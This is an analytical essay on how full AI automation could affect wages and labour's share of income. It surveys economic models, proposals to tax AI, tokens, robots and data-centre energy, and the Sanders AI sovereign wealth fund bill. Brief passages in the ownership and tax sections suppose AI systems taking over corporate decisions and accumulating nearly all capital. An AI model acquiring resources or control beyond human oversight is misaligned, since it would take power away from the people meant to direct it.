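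Inheritance would matter more too. Today young people can save from their wages, and new entrepreneurs become richer than the heirs to old fortunes. In a fully automated economy, machines that somebody already owned would do the entrepreneur's work, and an heir who spent the family's money could never earn it back. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes underused workers more productive.

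Trammell and Patel argue that a global, highly progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. It would have to be global because factories that need no local workers could move to wherever the tax was lowest. They accept that a tax on consumption could even out how much people can spend, but it would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, with a few people.

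### What would happen to wages

Labour's share can shrink while wages rise, so the essay leaves the future of pay open. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models future pay directly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. The model treats production as a list of tasks, all hard to do without, and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Workers can do any task, while machines can do only those below a frontier that rises over time.

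The table applies the model's equations to an economy with nine machines per worker, in which a machine does as much as a person at any task it can do. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5. If machines can do a fraction *a* of the tasks, then up to 90 per cent:

output per worker = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ 9 + (1 − a)²)

wage = (1 − a)² × (output per worker)²

| Tasks machines can do | 0% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
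|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1.0 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Wage | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Labour share | 100% | 90% | 62% | 36% | 10% | 10% |

Wages rise at first because machines produce plenty of some things, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once about 70 per cent of tasks are automated, wages fall because too many people crowd into too few tasks, as they once did in handloom weaving. From 90 per cent on, a worker earns only what a machine earns.

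Building more machines raises wages only if machines still can't do some tasks. Suppose the number of machines per worker grows from 9 to 99. If machines can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the wage rises from 1 to 30 and workers receive 55 per cent of output. If machines can do everything, the wage stays at 1 and workers receive 1 per cent. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a growth model on the same idea, and they call the slow human tasks "weak links". In their model, growth accelerates very slowly even when machines do most of the work.

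Korinek and Suh also simulate automation at different speeds. If machines master every task within twenty years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. Given the model's starting values, wages end up nearly two-thirds lower, while output grows by 18 per cent a year. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover in about the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. Wages can keep rising if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

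Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about pay. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as live performance. The economy needs more and more bottleneck work to keep growing, but not more supplementary work. As computing becomes plentiful, machines take on all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where they do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile. No worker can then earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If that computing costs £20,000 a year, no employer will pay a worker £25,000. Computing keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

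In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce things in the old way. If they could produce more there than they add to the AI economy, then in a competitive market they would already have moved there.

Restrepo's result doesn't contradict Korinek and Suh, because he starts from an economy with no computing at all. The wage in the table is 1 with either no automation or full automation, which fits his result, but a worker who had been earning 4.3 would have lost most of their pay. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, similarly object that today's workers already live with partial automation and may not gain from full automation. The AI-free zone would also need land and materials, and the AI economy could outbid it for them.

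In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if firms have to wait for more computing power. But if computing power is already plentiful when machines gain a new ability, pay in an occupation can drop at once.

### Albrecht on labour's share and capital taxes

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) agrees that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but argues that reaching 70 or 80 per cent is very different from reaching 100. As long as workers earn something, their share can vanish only if capital grows forever. For that to happen, the return on capital must always cover both the return savers demand and the value machines lose. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete quickly, so the required return is high. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, the return must stay above 33 per cent however much capital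 already exists.

That is a high bar today, but it may not be one when machines build machines. Forethought, a research organisation, uses data on what industries buy from one another to estimate that a self-replicating economy with free labour could double in size roughly every year. This year's chip loses value because next year's does more for the same money, but that improvement also makes it cheaper to add to the stock.

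Albrecht's point about land is stronger. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, capital eventually stops growing. But this makes workers worse off, because wages fall to what a machine earns even if there are some tasks machines can never do. Inequality could also become extreme without capital's share of income reaching 100 per cent. If owners received 80 per cent of all income, people who own no capital would have to divide the remaining 20 per cent.

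His objection to the capital tax is stronger. Savers who insist on a certain return after tax will invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less capital to work with, and their wages fall. In the σ = 2 column of the first table, with four units of capital, each unit earns 28 and workers earn 84. If the government takes 30 per cent of the return and owners refuse to accept less than 28 after tax, the stock of capital shrinks to one unit, which earns 40 before tax and 28 after it. Wages fall to 60 and the tax raises 12, so workers have 72 instead of 84 even if they receive all the revenue.

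But this result depends on workers needing the machines. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages are 60 however much capital there is, and the tax cannot push them down. The tax still slows growth. In Korinek and Suh's formula for a fully automated economy, a 30 per cent tax on the gross return to capital would cut growth from 18 per cent a year to 10.5. The same tax could therefore hurt workers in the decades before full automation, while its revenue could be their main source of income afterwards.

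### Would people still pay for human work?

Ben Thompson thinks people will always want things from other people, including art, conversation and romance. He finds it inconsistent to assume that envy will survive in a world of plenty but that the desire for human company will not create jobs. Imas described supporting evidence to Patel from an experiment with real money. People valued an art print much more if a person rather than an AI had made it, although they offered a lot less for the human print when there were 500 copies. Imas also expects people to keep doing some of the work in jobs that are mostly automated. For example, a doctor might leave the paperwork to machines but still give patients the diagnosis in person.

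This could keep labour's share high if people ran out of machine-made things to want. Trammell accepted in the same interview that this might happen, but he expects machines to keep producing new things. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past, who might have predicted that automation would give people all the yurts, yogurt and horse transport they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

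Investment also limits labour's share, because machines could do all the building that savings pay for. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, 56 per cent of output eventually goes into investment. Even if people spent everything else on human services, labour's share could not exceed 44 per cent, well below this year's record low of 52.8 per cent in American business. Demand for human company could keep many people in work, but labour's share would probably still fall.

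Thompson also asks why it should matter who owns the robots if everybody can have everything. Somebody with no income cannot buy even very cheap goods, so this would still require some redistribution, though perhaps not much. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, argues that such a rich economy could support everybody in comfort with a very low tax. He would happily accept a long and prosperous life while other people owned galaxies, but he worries that inequality of wealth turns into inequality of power. Trammell and Patel share that worry, which is why they want to spread ownership as well as income.

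### Would ownership survive?

Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with such abilities still under human control and still governed by the property law of 2025. Zvi lists other assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: humanity survives, people remain the main owners of capital and invest it sensibly, and property rights hold at any scale. He thinks their conclusion obviously follows from these assumptions, but he does not believe in the world it describes. He argues that if the law let AIs own property, those instructed to seek the highest returns would end up with nearly all of it.

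These are good reasons not to read the essay as a forecast. But if people keep control of AI, somebody will still have to decide who gets the income, and uncertainty about property law does not obviously help people who own nothing. When the weavers petitioned Parliament, it defended property and let their trade collapse. Any new rules would depend on who was in power at the time, and people whose work nobody needed might have little power.

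Zvi's point about control is harder to answer. Most of Anthropic's shareholders have a right to its profits but almost no say in how it is run. If AIs made the decisions, even the largest owners might have as little say, and their income would last only as long as whoever was in charge kept paying it.

### Signs that the economy is getting close

If the economy were approaching full automation, wages would fall across most occupations while output grew faster, and people who lost their jobs would find machines already doing the jobs they might move to. None of this has happened on a large scale. Imas says that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs has been higher only in 2000. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found no widespread displacement, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, but the employment gap for young workers had widened to 19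 per cent, from 13 per cent in the first version.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators of a shift to rapid growth driven by automation. On 1 July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private business assets. Both were rising long before the recent advances in AI, so they are a poor measure of its effects. Growth in output and productivity showed no break with the past. Real interest rates should rise during such a shift, because machines that can copy themselves would offer high returns, but so far rates are only mildly elevated.

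The most useful indicator may be the share of each dollar of spending that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. The share would be 100 per cent for a product made with no human work at any stage, including the making of the machines. Trammell puts the figure for American computers and electronics at around 50 per cent, and the lab finds it flat or slightly falling. High profits could also raise the share, but a figure close to 100 per cent would leave almost nothing to pay workers anywhere in the chain.

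Spending on AI suggests that buyers are not running out of uses for it. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. The cost of each unit of output therefore fell by nearly 90 per cent a year. If buyers were losing interest, total spending would have fallen too. Much of the money, however, was a bet on future demand.

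Restrepo's figures allow a rough guess at how far away this economy is. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of those computers. Korinek and McKelvey find that American AI computing capacity has been more than tripling each year. If the world's computing tripled every year from 2023, it would match humanity's in ten to fifteen years, and in Restrepo's formula labour's share could then be no more than half. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing can keep growing at its historical pace, because chips are improving more slowly than they used to and further growth will depend more on spending. The guess also assumes that machines use computing as efficiently as brains do, and it leaves out the robots needed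 for physical work.

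## Taxing production, machines and AI use

In the 1820s and 1830s, some MPs wanted to tax power looms to help handloom weavers compete. They could have taxed each loom, the cloth it wove or its owner's profit, and each tax would have fallen on different people. Governments face the same choice with AI, and their budgets depend on it. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). A large fall in pay could therefore leave the government less money to help the workers affected.

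### What each tax measures

The incidence of a tax is the question of who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who sends the money to the government. A data centre's owners can add a tax to their prices if their customers have no alternative, but if the customers can switch to an untaxed competitor, the owners have to take the tax out of their profits or pay their staff and suppliers less.

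| Tax on | What the government measures | Who probably bears it | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Sales, before any costs | Customers, or the owners and staff of firms that cannot raise prices | Merge with a supplier, or sell from abroad |
| Profits | Sales minus costs | Mostly owners, if the tax spares an ordinary return | Report the profit in a low-tax country |
| Capital | The value of machines, buildings or shares, or the income from them | Owners at first, and workers later if investment falls | Move the capital, or undervalue it |
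| Robots | The number or price of machines that replace workers | Firms that automate, and their customers | Call the robot ordinary equipment |
| Tokens | The text or data a model processes, or its sale value | Mostly people and firms that use AI | Redefine the token, or run an open-weight model privately |
| Data-centre energy | Kilowatt-hours | Cloud customers, or owners if customers can go abroad | Move the data centre, or use less power |

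Electricity is the easiest of these to measure because utilities already meter it. But Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that it is much harder to separate the electricity a company uses for AI from what it uses for other computing.

Robots are harder to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks, "What counts as one robot?" South Korea, often credited with the first robot tax, didn't have to define a robot because it only reduced an existing tax break for firms that invest in automation.

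The companies that would pay a token tax define what counts as a token. If the tax were 1 cent per thousand tokens, a developer could halve its tax by making each token cover twice as much text, without changing the service. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) criticises token counts for this reason. Taxing a percentage of the sale value solves the problem, because a token that covers twice as much text should sell for twice the price. *Position* recommends a percentage tax, with the cloud provider reporting what each developer owes.

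Leahey (2026) quotes a column pointing out that a bill from Senator Mark Kelly puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. This definition is badly flawed because the amount of data is a poor guide to the amount of computing. A one-line question can take a model an hour to answer, while a large video file may need hardly any processing.

Profits are well defined in law, but the leading AI developers have not made enough profit to tax. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

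### A bakery and a software firm

Suppose a bakery with high costs and a software firm with low costs each sell £1,000 of goods a week. These costs include the owner's ordinary income, so the profit left over is rent.

| | Bakery | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Costs, including the owner's ordinary income | £960 | £640 |
| Pure profit | £40 | £360 |
| Left after a 10% tax on sales | −£60 | £260 |
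| Left after a 50% tax on pure profit | £20 | £180 |

Either tax would raise £200 if both firms stayed open. But the tax on sales takes £100 from a bakery with only £40 to spare. If the bakery closes, the government collects £100 instead of £200 and the staff lose their jobs. The tax on pure profit can't close either firm, because it leaves the owners half their profit. It also gives them no reason to change their prices or produce less, since the prices and output that earned them the most before the tax still do.

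The bakery could survive the sales tax by raising its prices nearly 7 per cent, provided it lost no customers. It is more likely to keep them if every other bakery pays the tax too, and then people who buy bread bear most of the cost.

Actual profit taxes are not as harmless as this one. Suppose £100 of the bakery's costs is its owner's ordinary income, which the tax office does not count as a cost. It calculates a profit of £140 and takes £70. The owner keeps £70, less than the £100 needed to make staying worthwhile, and will eventually do something else. A profit tax therefore needs generous deductions for what owners have invested.

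### The case against taxing inputs

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the things that firms use to make other things, even if all its other taxes distort people's choices.

Suppose a job costs £100 if a worker does it and £90 if a machine does. A 20 per cent tax on the machine raises its cost to £108, so the firm hires the worker. The country has used £10 more of its resources than it needed to, and the tax has raised nothing. The government would do better to let the firm choose the cheaper method and then tax incomes or finished products, because there would be more to share out.

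Taxes on inputs also accumulate as goods pass from firm to firm. Suppose a developer sells £100 of tokens to a software company, which adds £100 of its own work and sells the result to the public. With a 10 per cent tax on every sale, the developer's tax is £10, the software company's price rises to £210 and the tax on that is £21. The total is £31, compared with £20 if only the final sale were taxed. If the developer owned the software company, there would be no taxable sale between them, so the tax would favour companies that produce their own inputs.

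Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, applies the theorem to computing power. He argues that a government that wants to redistribute should leave production alone and "tax the coconuts", meaning what the economy produces. He also asks whether it should subsidise computing. The economist Simon Johnson, who has written with Acemoglu on the cotton industry, has instead called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. Cato Institute (2026) quotes him in an article that rejects the idea that the tax code favours capital.

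### When a small robot tax helps

The theorem assumes that a government has enough different taxes to influence every price in the economy. It would need to be able to tax two people with the same income differently if they did different kinds of work. Governments usually can't do this, which creates an exception for robots.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) study an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. Suppose a machine operator earns £400 for a 40-hour week, an engineer earns £40 an hour, and the government wants to give £100 to anybody who earns £400. The engineer could work only ten hours, earn £400 and also collect the £100, so the government has to keep the payment small to discourage this. A robot tax raises the operator's pay relative to the engineer's. The engineer would then have to work longer to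 earn the same as the operator, so cutting hours to claim the payment becomes less attractive and the government can make the payment larger.

The best tax on robots in their model is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent from 2028, 0.6 per cent from 2038 and zero after that. The actual tax in the United States was about 1.8 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. The model's tax falls to zero because it is meant to help older routine workers, who chose their occupation before the robots came and can no longer change it. Once they have retired, the tax has no purpose, and generous help for routine workers would discourage young people from learning other skills. A government would find it hard to keep to this plan, because each later decade would have a new group of routine workers it would want to help.

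Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* reaches a similar rate without modelling how robots do their work. The best tax depends mainly on how much robots change pay at different levels of income, which economists can estimate from data. One of the studies they used found that between 1990 and 2007, an extra robot for every thousand American workers lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that they put the best tax at between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, given current US income taxes. Werning says supporters of a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". He and Costinot expect the best rate to fall as robots spread, because one more robot will then make less difference to inequality.

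In *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), the economist Uwe Thuemmel finds that the rate should move in the opposite direction, from a subsidy while robots are expensive to a tax once they are cheap. But he also finds that changing the income tax would achieve most of the benefit, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment would add almost nothing. Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, recommend no robot tax in the long run because it would discourage investment.

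These studies disagree about when to tax robots, but none supports a heavy tax. They are less relevant to AI, because they mostly concern machines that replace people in low-paid routine work. Much of what AI does is office work, which tends to pay well. A tax that protected office workers could widen the gap between them and, say, care workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes the best policy only when office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs, and suggests this could happen soon.

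### Does the tax code favour machines?

The case against a robot tax is weaker if the rest of the tax system already pushes firms towards machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the American system does this. They estimate that the average tax rate on labour has been about 25 per cent for decades, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from about 15 per cent in the 1990s to about 5 per cent in the 2000s and 2010s.

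Suppose a worker would do a job for $100 and a machine would do it for $110. A 25 per cent tax on labour raises the cost of the worker to $125, while a 5 per cent tax on the machine raises its cost to $115.50. The firm buys the machine, although it would have hired the worker without the taxes.

Acemoglu and colleagues would rather correct the tax rates on capital and labour than add a new tax. They calculate that the best rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.78 of a percentage point, which is only about a ninth of the seven points that labour's share has lost since 2000. They recommend an extra tax on automation only if that reform is impossible. Their reason for the tax is that, in their model, the last tasks firms automate displace workers but save very little money.

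One cause of the low tax rate on machines is bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the whole cost of equipment from its profit at once instead of over the equipment's life. A deduction is worth more the sooner a business can take it. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* presents cutting back bonus depreciation as one of its main remedies.

Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that Acemoglu and colleagues count the job a self-checkout machine takes away but overlook that the cashier can now do something more useful. The objection is fair when the shop has other work to offer, but it assumes away the problem if the cashier can't find other work.

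### Taxing AI as consumption

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish taxes on AI services that people consume from taxes on AI that firms use to produce other things. They would accept a token tax on a student's use of a chatbot but not on a factory's or laboratory's use of AI, and they oppose taxes on owning robots or computing power. They compare taxing AI hardware now to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

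Such a tax would avoid the pile-up in the software example, but it wouldn't reach a company that replaces its customer service staff with AI. Business and personal use are also hard to separate, since the same person may use one subscription for work and for recipes. Countries with a value-added tax deal with this by letting registered businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy.

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, such as income from land, from data that nobody else can copy, or from a monopoly in AI. The tax on the software firm's £360 is a tax of this kind. A tax on rents would also suit chipmakers' profits fairly well, if those profits come from scarcity that investment can't quickly fix. But it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for an expensive, risky investment that paid off.

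Their advice changes if AI systems eventually run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. That would leave little pay, profit or human spending to tax, so governments might have to tax the systems' accumulation of resources directly. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no say in the analysis.

Consumption taxes take a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's, because poor families spend nearly all they earn. Korinek and Lockwood answer that a government can charge higher rates to people who spend more, by taxing each person's income minus savings. But this would still leave ownership with a few people, which is Trammell and Patel's objection to consumption taxes.

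### The proposals in Congress

American politicians proposed many AI taxes in 2026, and Ramzanali's list of 34 includes several that states could adopt on their own. Virginia has already approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

| Proposed by | What it would do | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Tax AI tokens or revenue | Bill introduced 6 August |
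| Senator Warren | Tax the energy data centres use | Magazine article in May |
| Senator Wyden | Tax data-centre operators' sales and end some of their tax breaks | White paper on 6 August |
| Representative Salinas | Charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill introduced in August |
| Senator Warner | End bonus depreciation for AI data centres | Bill introduced in July |

The Casar bill, H.R. 10044, would charge large AI companies 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that these rates would apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or less and would increase if unemployment rose further. In an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said he used two measures to stop companies from gaming the definition of a token.

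A developer owes more under the token measure than under the revenue measure only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. This could happen to a company that gives much of its service away, because PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* bases the token measure on the tokens' fair market value. If a developer earns $100 from tokens that would have sold for $200, it owes $4 on the tokens rather than $3 on the revenue.

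*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a tax on companies that run open-weight models, since these models have no seller to tax. A company would pay only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. This rule would be hard to enforce because the payroll evidence so far suggests that employers have mainly stopped hiring beginners, and a tax inspector would struggle to prove that a company would otherwise have hired somebody.

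PRIA notes that the bill uses U-4, a broad measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work. Tying the tax rate to unemployment would bring in more money when more people need help. But U-4 counts people regardless of why they are out of work, so an ordinary recession would raise the tax on AI just as companies' sales were weakening.

Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the 3 per cent tax covered all of it, it would raise about $800 million a quarter, or a little over $3 billion a year, with more from Google and others. The money would fund a new agency to create jobs in fields such as child care and housebuilding. At $80,000 a job, $3.2 billion would pay for 40,000 jobs. A 1 per cent tax on NVIDIA's operating profit would raise nearly as much as the tax on both developers, because so much of the profit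 in AI is in chips.

Elizabeth Warren proposed her energy tax in *Time* magazine, along with a wealth tax and a minimum tax on companies. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the energy tax in the Salinas bill would apply to data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, and that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year would pay about $8.8 million.

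Ron Wyden would tax data-centre operators' gross receipts, so his tax would work like the sales tax in the bakery example. It would hurt a specialist that borrows heavily to rent out computing on thin margins much more than it would hurt Amazon. Wyden invited comments until the end of August and expected to publish a draft in the autumn. He wants to prioritise people harmed by the changes AI brings.

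None of these proposals was close to becoming law before the November elections. The Casar bill went to two House committees and had not come to a vote by late August, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* reports that a tax expert at the accounting firm PwC said in September he was "not hearing anything" about AI taxes from Republicans. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

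The next Congress could start again. The Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, so they have an advantage over most other AI legislation. But Donald Trump can veto them, and on 31 August he posted that only communities that want to be "backwards and poor" should reject data centres. November's ballot measures suggest that many voters disagree with him.

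### Raising money or slowing AI down

Supporters of AI taxes give different reasons for them. Bill Gates argues that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", and that governments will need other revenue if fewer people pay income tax. Dario Amodei, whose own company would pay, expects inequality extreme enough to justify higher taxes on moral grounds. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) also quotes his warning to billionaires that if they do not support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Casar writes in The American Prospect that he wants to fund jobs and slow job losses.

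The last two aims conflict. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that a tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply also shrinks the tax base. The Casar bill's tax of 2 or 3 per cent is clearly a way to raise money. Suppose AI costing $6,000 a year can do a job that pays $60,000. A 3 per cent tax adds $180 to the cost of the AI, which the employer will hardly notice. It would take a 900 per cent tax to make the AI cost as much as the worker.

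The evidence for Gates's point about lost revenue is mixed. In a model by Rebelo and colleagues, automation raises total tax revenue even as routine workers earn less. Gordon and Patel describe a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner that reaches a similar result for the federal budget. Official forecasts have federal debt growing from 101 per cent of national output today to 175 per cent in 2056. In every scenario the three economists tried, AI lowered the 2056 figure, by 39 to 49 percentage points.

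The largest reduction came in the scenario where workers lost their jobs to AI and the gains went to the rich. This is good evidence that the government could afford to help displaced workers if AI makes the economy grow as much as the study assumes. The study also found that taxing the gains on capital at ordinary rates would bring debt below its present level, which no proposed AI tax could do.

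### Growth, relocation and waiting for evidence

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, opposes AI taxes because "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", and he would rather AI decisions be made in America than in China. Ricardo made much the same argument when he defended machinery in Parliament in 1823. How far the argument applies depends on what the government taxes. A tax on electricity or on data-centre operators gives the operators a reason to build abroad, and the Tax Foundation's experts make this complaint about Wyden's and Warner's plans. Operators could not all leave quickly, because large power connections take years to arrange anywhere. Local governments would still lose revenue if operators left. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), an opponent of special AI taxes notes that Loudoun County in Virginia lowered residents' taxes in 2025, partly because data centres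 there pay so much property tax.

A tax on what customers buy is much harder to escape by moving. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a levy on AI value recognised in Britain raises the same amount whether the servers are in London or Oregon, assuming Britain can make foreign sellers pay. An American version would have to exempt exports to avoid putting American developers at a disadvantage abroad. Rounds's objection is therefore strong against Warren's and Wyden's taxes but weaker against a well-designed tax on AI sales.

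ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation lowers prices, which leads people to buy more and firms to hire more. Cheap yarn created more work for handloom weavers in this way, but the power loom did not. ITIF prefers spending on training and better unemployment insurance, which would also need funding.

The Tax Foundation wants to wait for more evidence. Its analyst Alex Muresianu told Roll Call in June that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized", and Sam Altman had said in May that a jobs apocalypse looked less likely than he had feared. The foundation advises against designing taxes for "outlandish" scenarios and prefers changes that would make sense anyway, such as taxing consumption more. The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the Casar bill, replies that if the predictions about AI are wrong, the tax will raise little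 money. Her reply addresses cost well, since a small tax on a small industry does little damage. But AI could also earn a great deal without putting many people out of work, and the tax would then raise a lot of money to address large job losses that had not happened.

Opponents of new taxes also point out that existing taxes already apply to gains from AI. Investors pay capital gains tax when they sell shares at a profit. But they can delay selling indefinitely, and under American law, people who inherit shares owe no capital gains tax on the increase in value before the owner's death. Anthropic's founders and early investors may never sell many of their shares, which is one reason some politicians want companies to pay a tax in shares instead of cash.

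## Giving the public a share of ownership

A company that pays a tax in shares makes the public one of its owners. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion but makes no profit yet. A 10 per cent tax on its profits raises nothing, while a 10 per cent stake is already worth $10 billion, because investors will pay for profits they expect later. The stake will be worth $30 billion if the company's value grows to $300 billion, and nothing if the company fails. Most shares also carry votes, so the public may gain some say in what the company does.

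The United States already takes 21 per cent of company profits in tax, which makes the government something like a silent partner in every profitable business. But it has no vote, has to wait for a profit, and loses revenue when a company reports its profit in another country. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's law article *Sharing the Algorithm*, which is behind the best-known plan for public ownership of AI, adds that a tax paid in shares can also reach organisations that are exempt from income tax.

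### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. His office describes it as a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Under the bill, a company would pay by issuing new shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

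The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would cover NVIDIA as well as the AI developers. Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, compared with the roughly two years AT&T had to break itself up in the 1980s.

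The shares would go into a fund run by a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, could not own shares in AI companies, and could not work for an AI company until five years after their service ended.

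The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. With half of the votes, it could block a decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. At Anthropic, the founders' narrow majority would drop to about 25 per cent. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the other shareholders' interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

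The bill, numbered S. 4825, had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and the Republican Congress was unlikely to pass it. The idea is more popular with the public. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June thought AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund.

### What the fund could pay

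*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill allows Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, less running costs. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million people. The last column of the table shows what each person would receive if the companies paid dividends of 1 per cent of their value, about what large American companies typically pay.

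| Value of the fund | 5% of the fund | Per person | Per person from 1% dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 trillion (values halve) | $175 billion | $510 | $100 |
| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $200 |
| $70 trillion (values rise tenfold) | $3.5 trillion | $10,200 | $2,000 |

Even $10,200 is only about two-thirds of the official poverty line for a person living alone, though a family of four would receive $40,800, which is above the line for a family that size. For the fund to reach $70 trillion, the companies would have to be worth $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year.

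The division is correct, but the money may not exist. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from dividends. Companies pay dividends to all their shareholders, so they would have to pay out $700 billion to give the fund $350 billion. That is more than twice NVIDIA's operating profit at its latest quarterly rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI are losing money. *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Sanders about unprofitable companies, he answered, "We will see what happens."

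Selling shares would raise the cash, but the text is less clear about whether this is allowed than the reports suggest. The wording, that no payment shall require a sale, does not quite ban sales. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz assume that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence. But a fund that sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares every year would have about half as many after 14 years, and its share of the votes would fall from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent.

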